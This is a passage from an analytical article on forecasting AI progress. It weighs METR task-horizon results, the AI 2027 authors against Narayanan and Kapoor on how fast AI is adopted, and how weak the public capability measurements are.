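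The two numbers measure slightly different things. If agents complete 46 percent of tasks lasting two to four hours but reach 80 percent only on tasks lasting 12 minutes, their success on real work falls very slowly as tasks get longer. Agents probably fail some short tasks for reasons other than length, such as missing information, and critics told Naam that some tasks may have been impossible. The data also don't rule out a large speed-up, because a researcher can run many agents and keep only the work that passes a check. But they are good evidence against treating METR's horizon as the length of job that someone can safely hand to AI.

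The *AI 2027* team responds to the argument about slow adoption by saying that an AI company doesn't need permission from a hospital or regulator to use AI in its own research, so the usual delays may hardly apply there, where they would matter most. Programmers have also adopted AI quickly. Kokotajlo and colleagues report that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, reached $2.5 billion in annualised revenue nine months after its release. US productivity growth, however, looks ordinary.

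So both sides can be right for now, with fast change inside AI companies and slow change in most of the economy. They disagree about whether AI can take over the parts of research that require judgement. The poor results on METR's open-ended tasks favour Narayanan and Kapoor, and the acceleration at Anthropic favours *AI 2027*.

### How weak the measurements are

Better public data would help settle the matter, but little exists. Costa audited the public evidence on 62 AI systems up to August 2026. Forecasters often connect compute with capability, yet only seven of the systems had both an estimate of training compute and a METR horizon. None of the closed models released in 2026 had a compute estimate, and none of the 35 open-weight models had a horizon. Of the 71 measurements in the audit, 52 came from METR's task-length programme. A flaw common to METR's tasks would affect all 52, and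 taking more measurements with those tasks would not average it out.

The forecasting panel's median prediction for the end of 2026 was about 3.5 hours at 80 percent success. That was far too low if Naam's figure of 26.7 hours is right, and far too high if the right figure is 12 minutes.

Published standard errors usually leave out this kind of uncertainty. In the illustration, doubling the new year's error to 0.40 cuts its weight from 0.2 to 0.06, and the gap takes about 21 years. But the older data have similar weaknesses. If the old rate's error is 0.20 instead of 0.10 and the new year's error stays at 0.20, the new year's weight rises to 0.5 and the gap takes 15 to 16 years. Poor measurement is therefore as much a reason to doubt the long-run view as to doubt the latest event.
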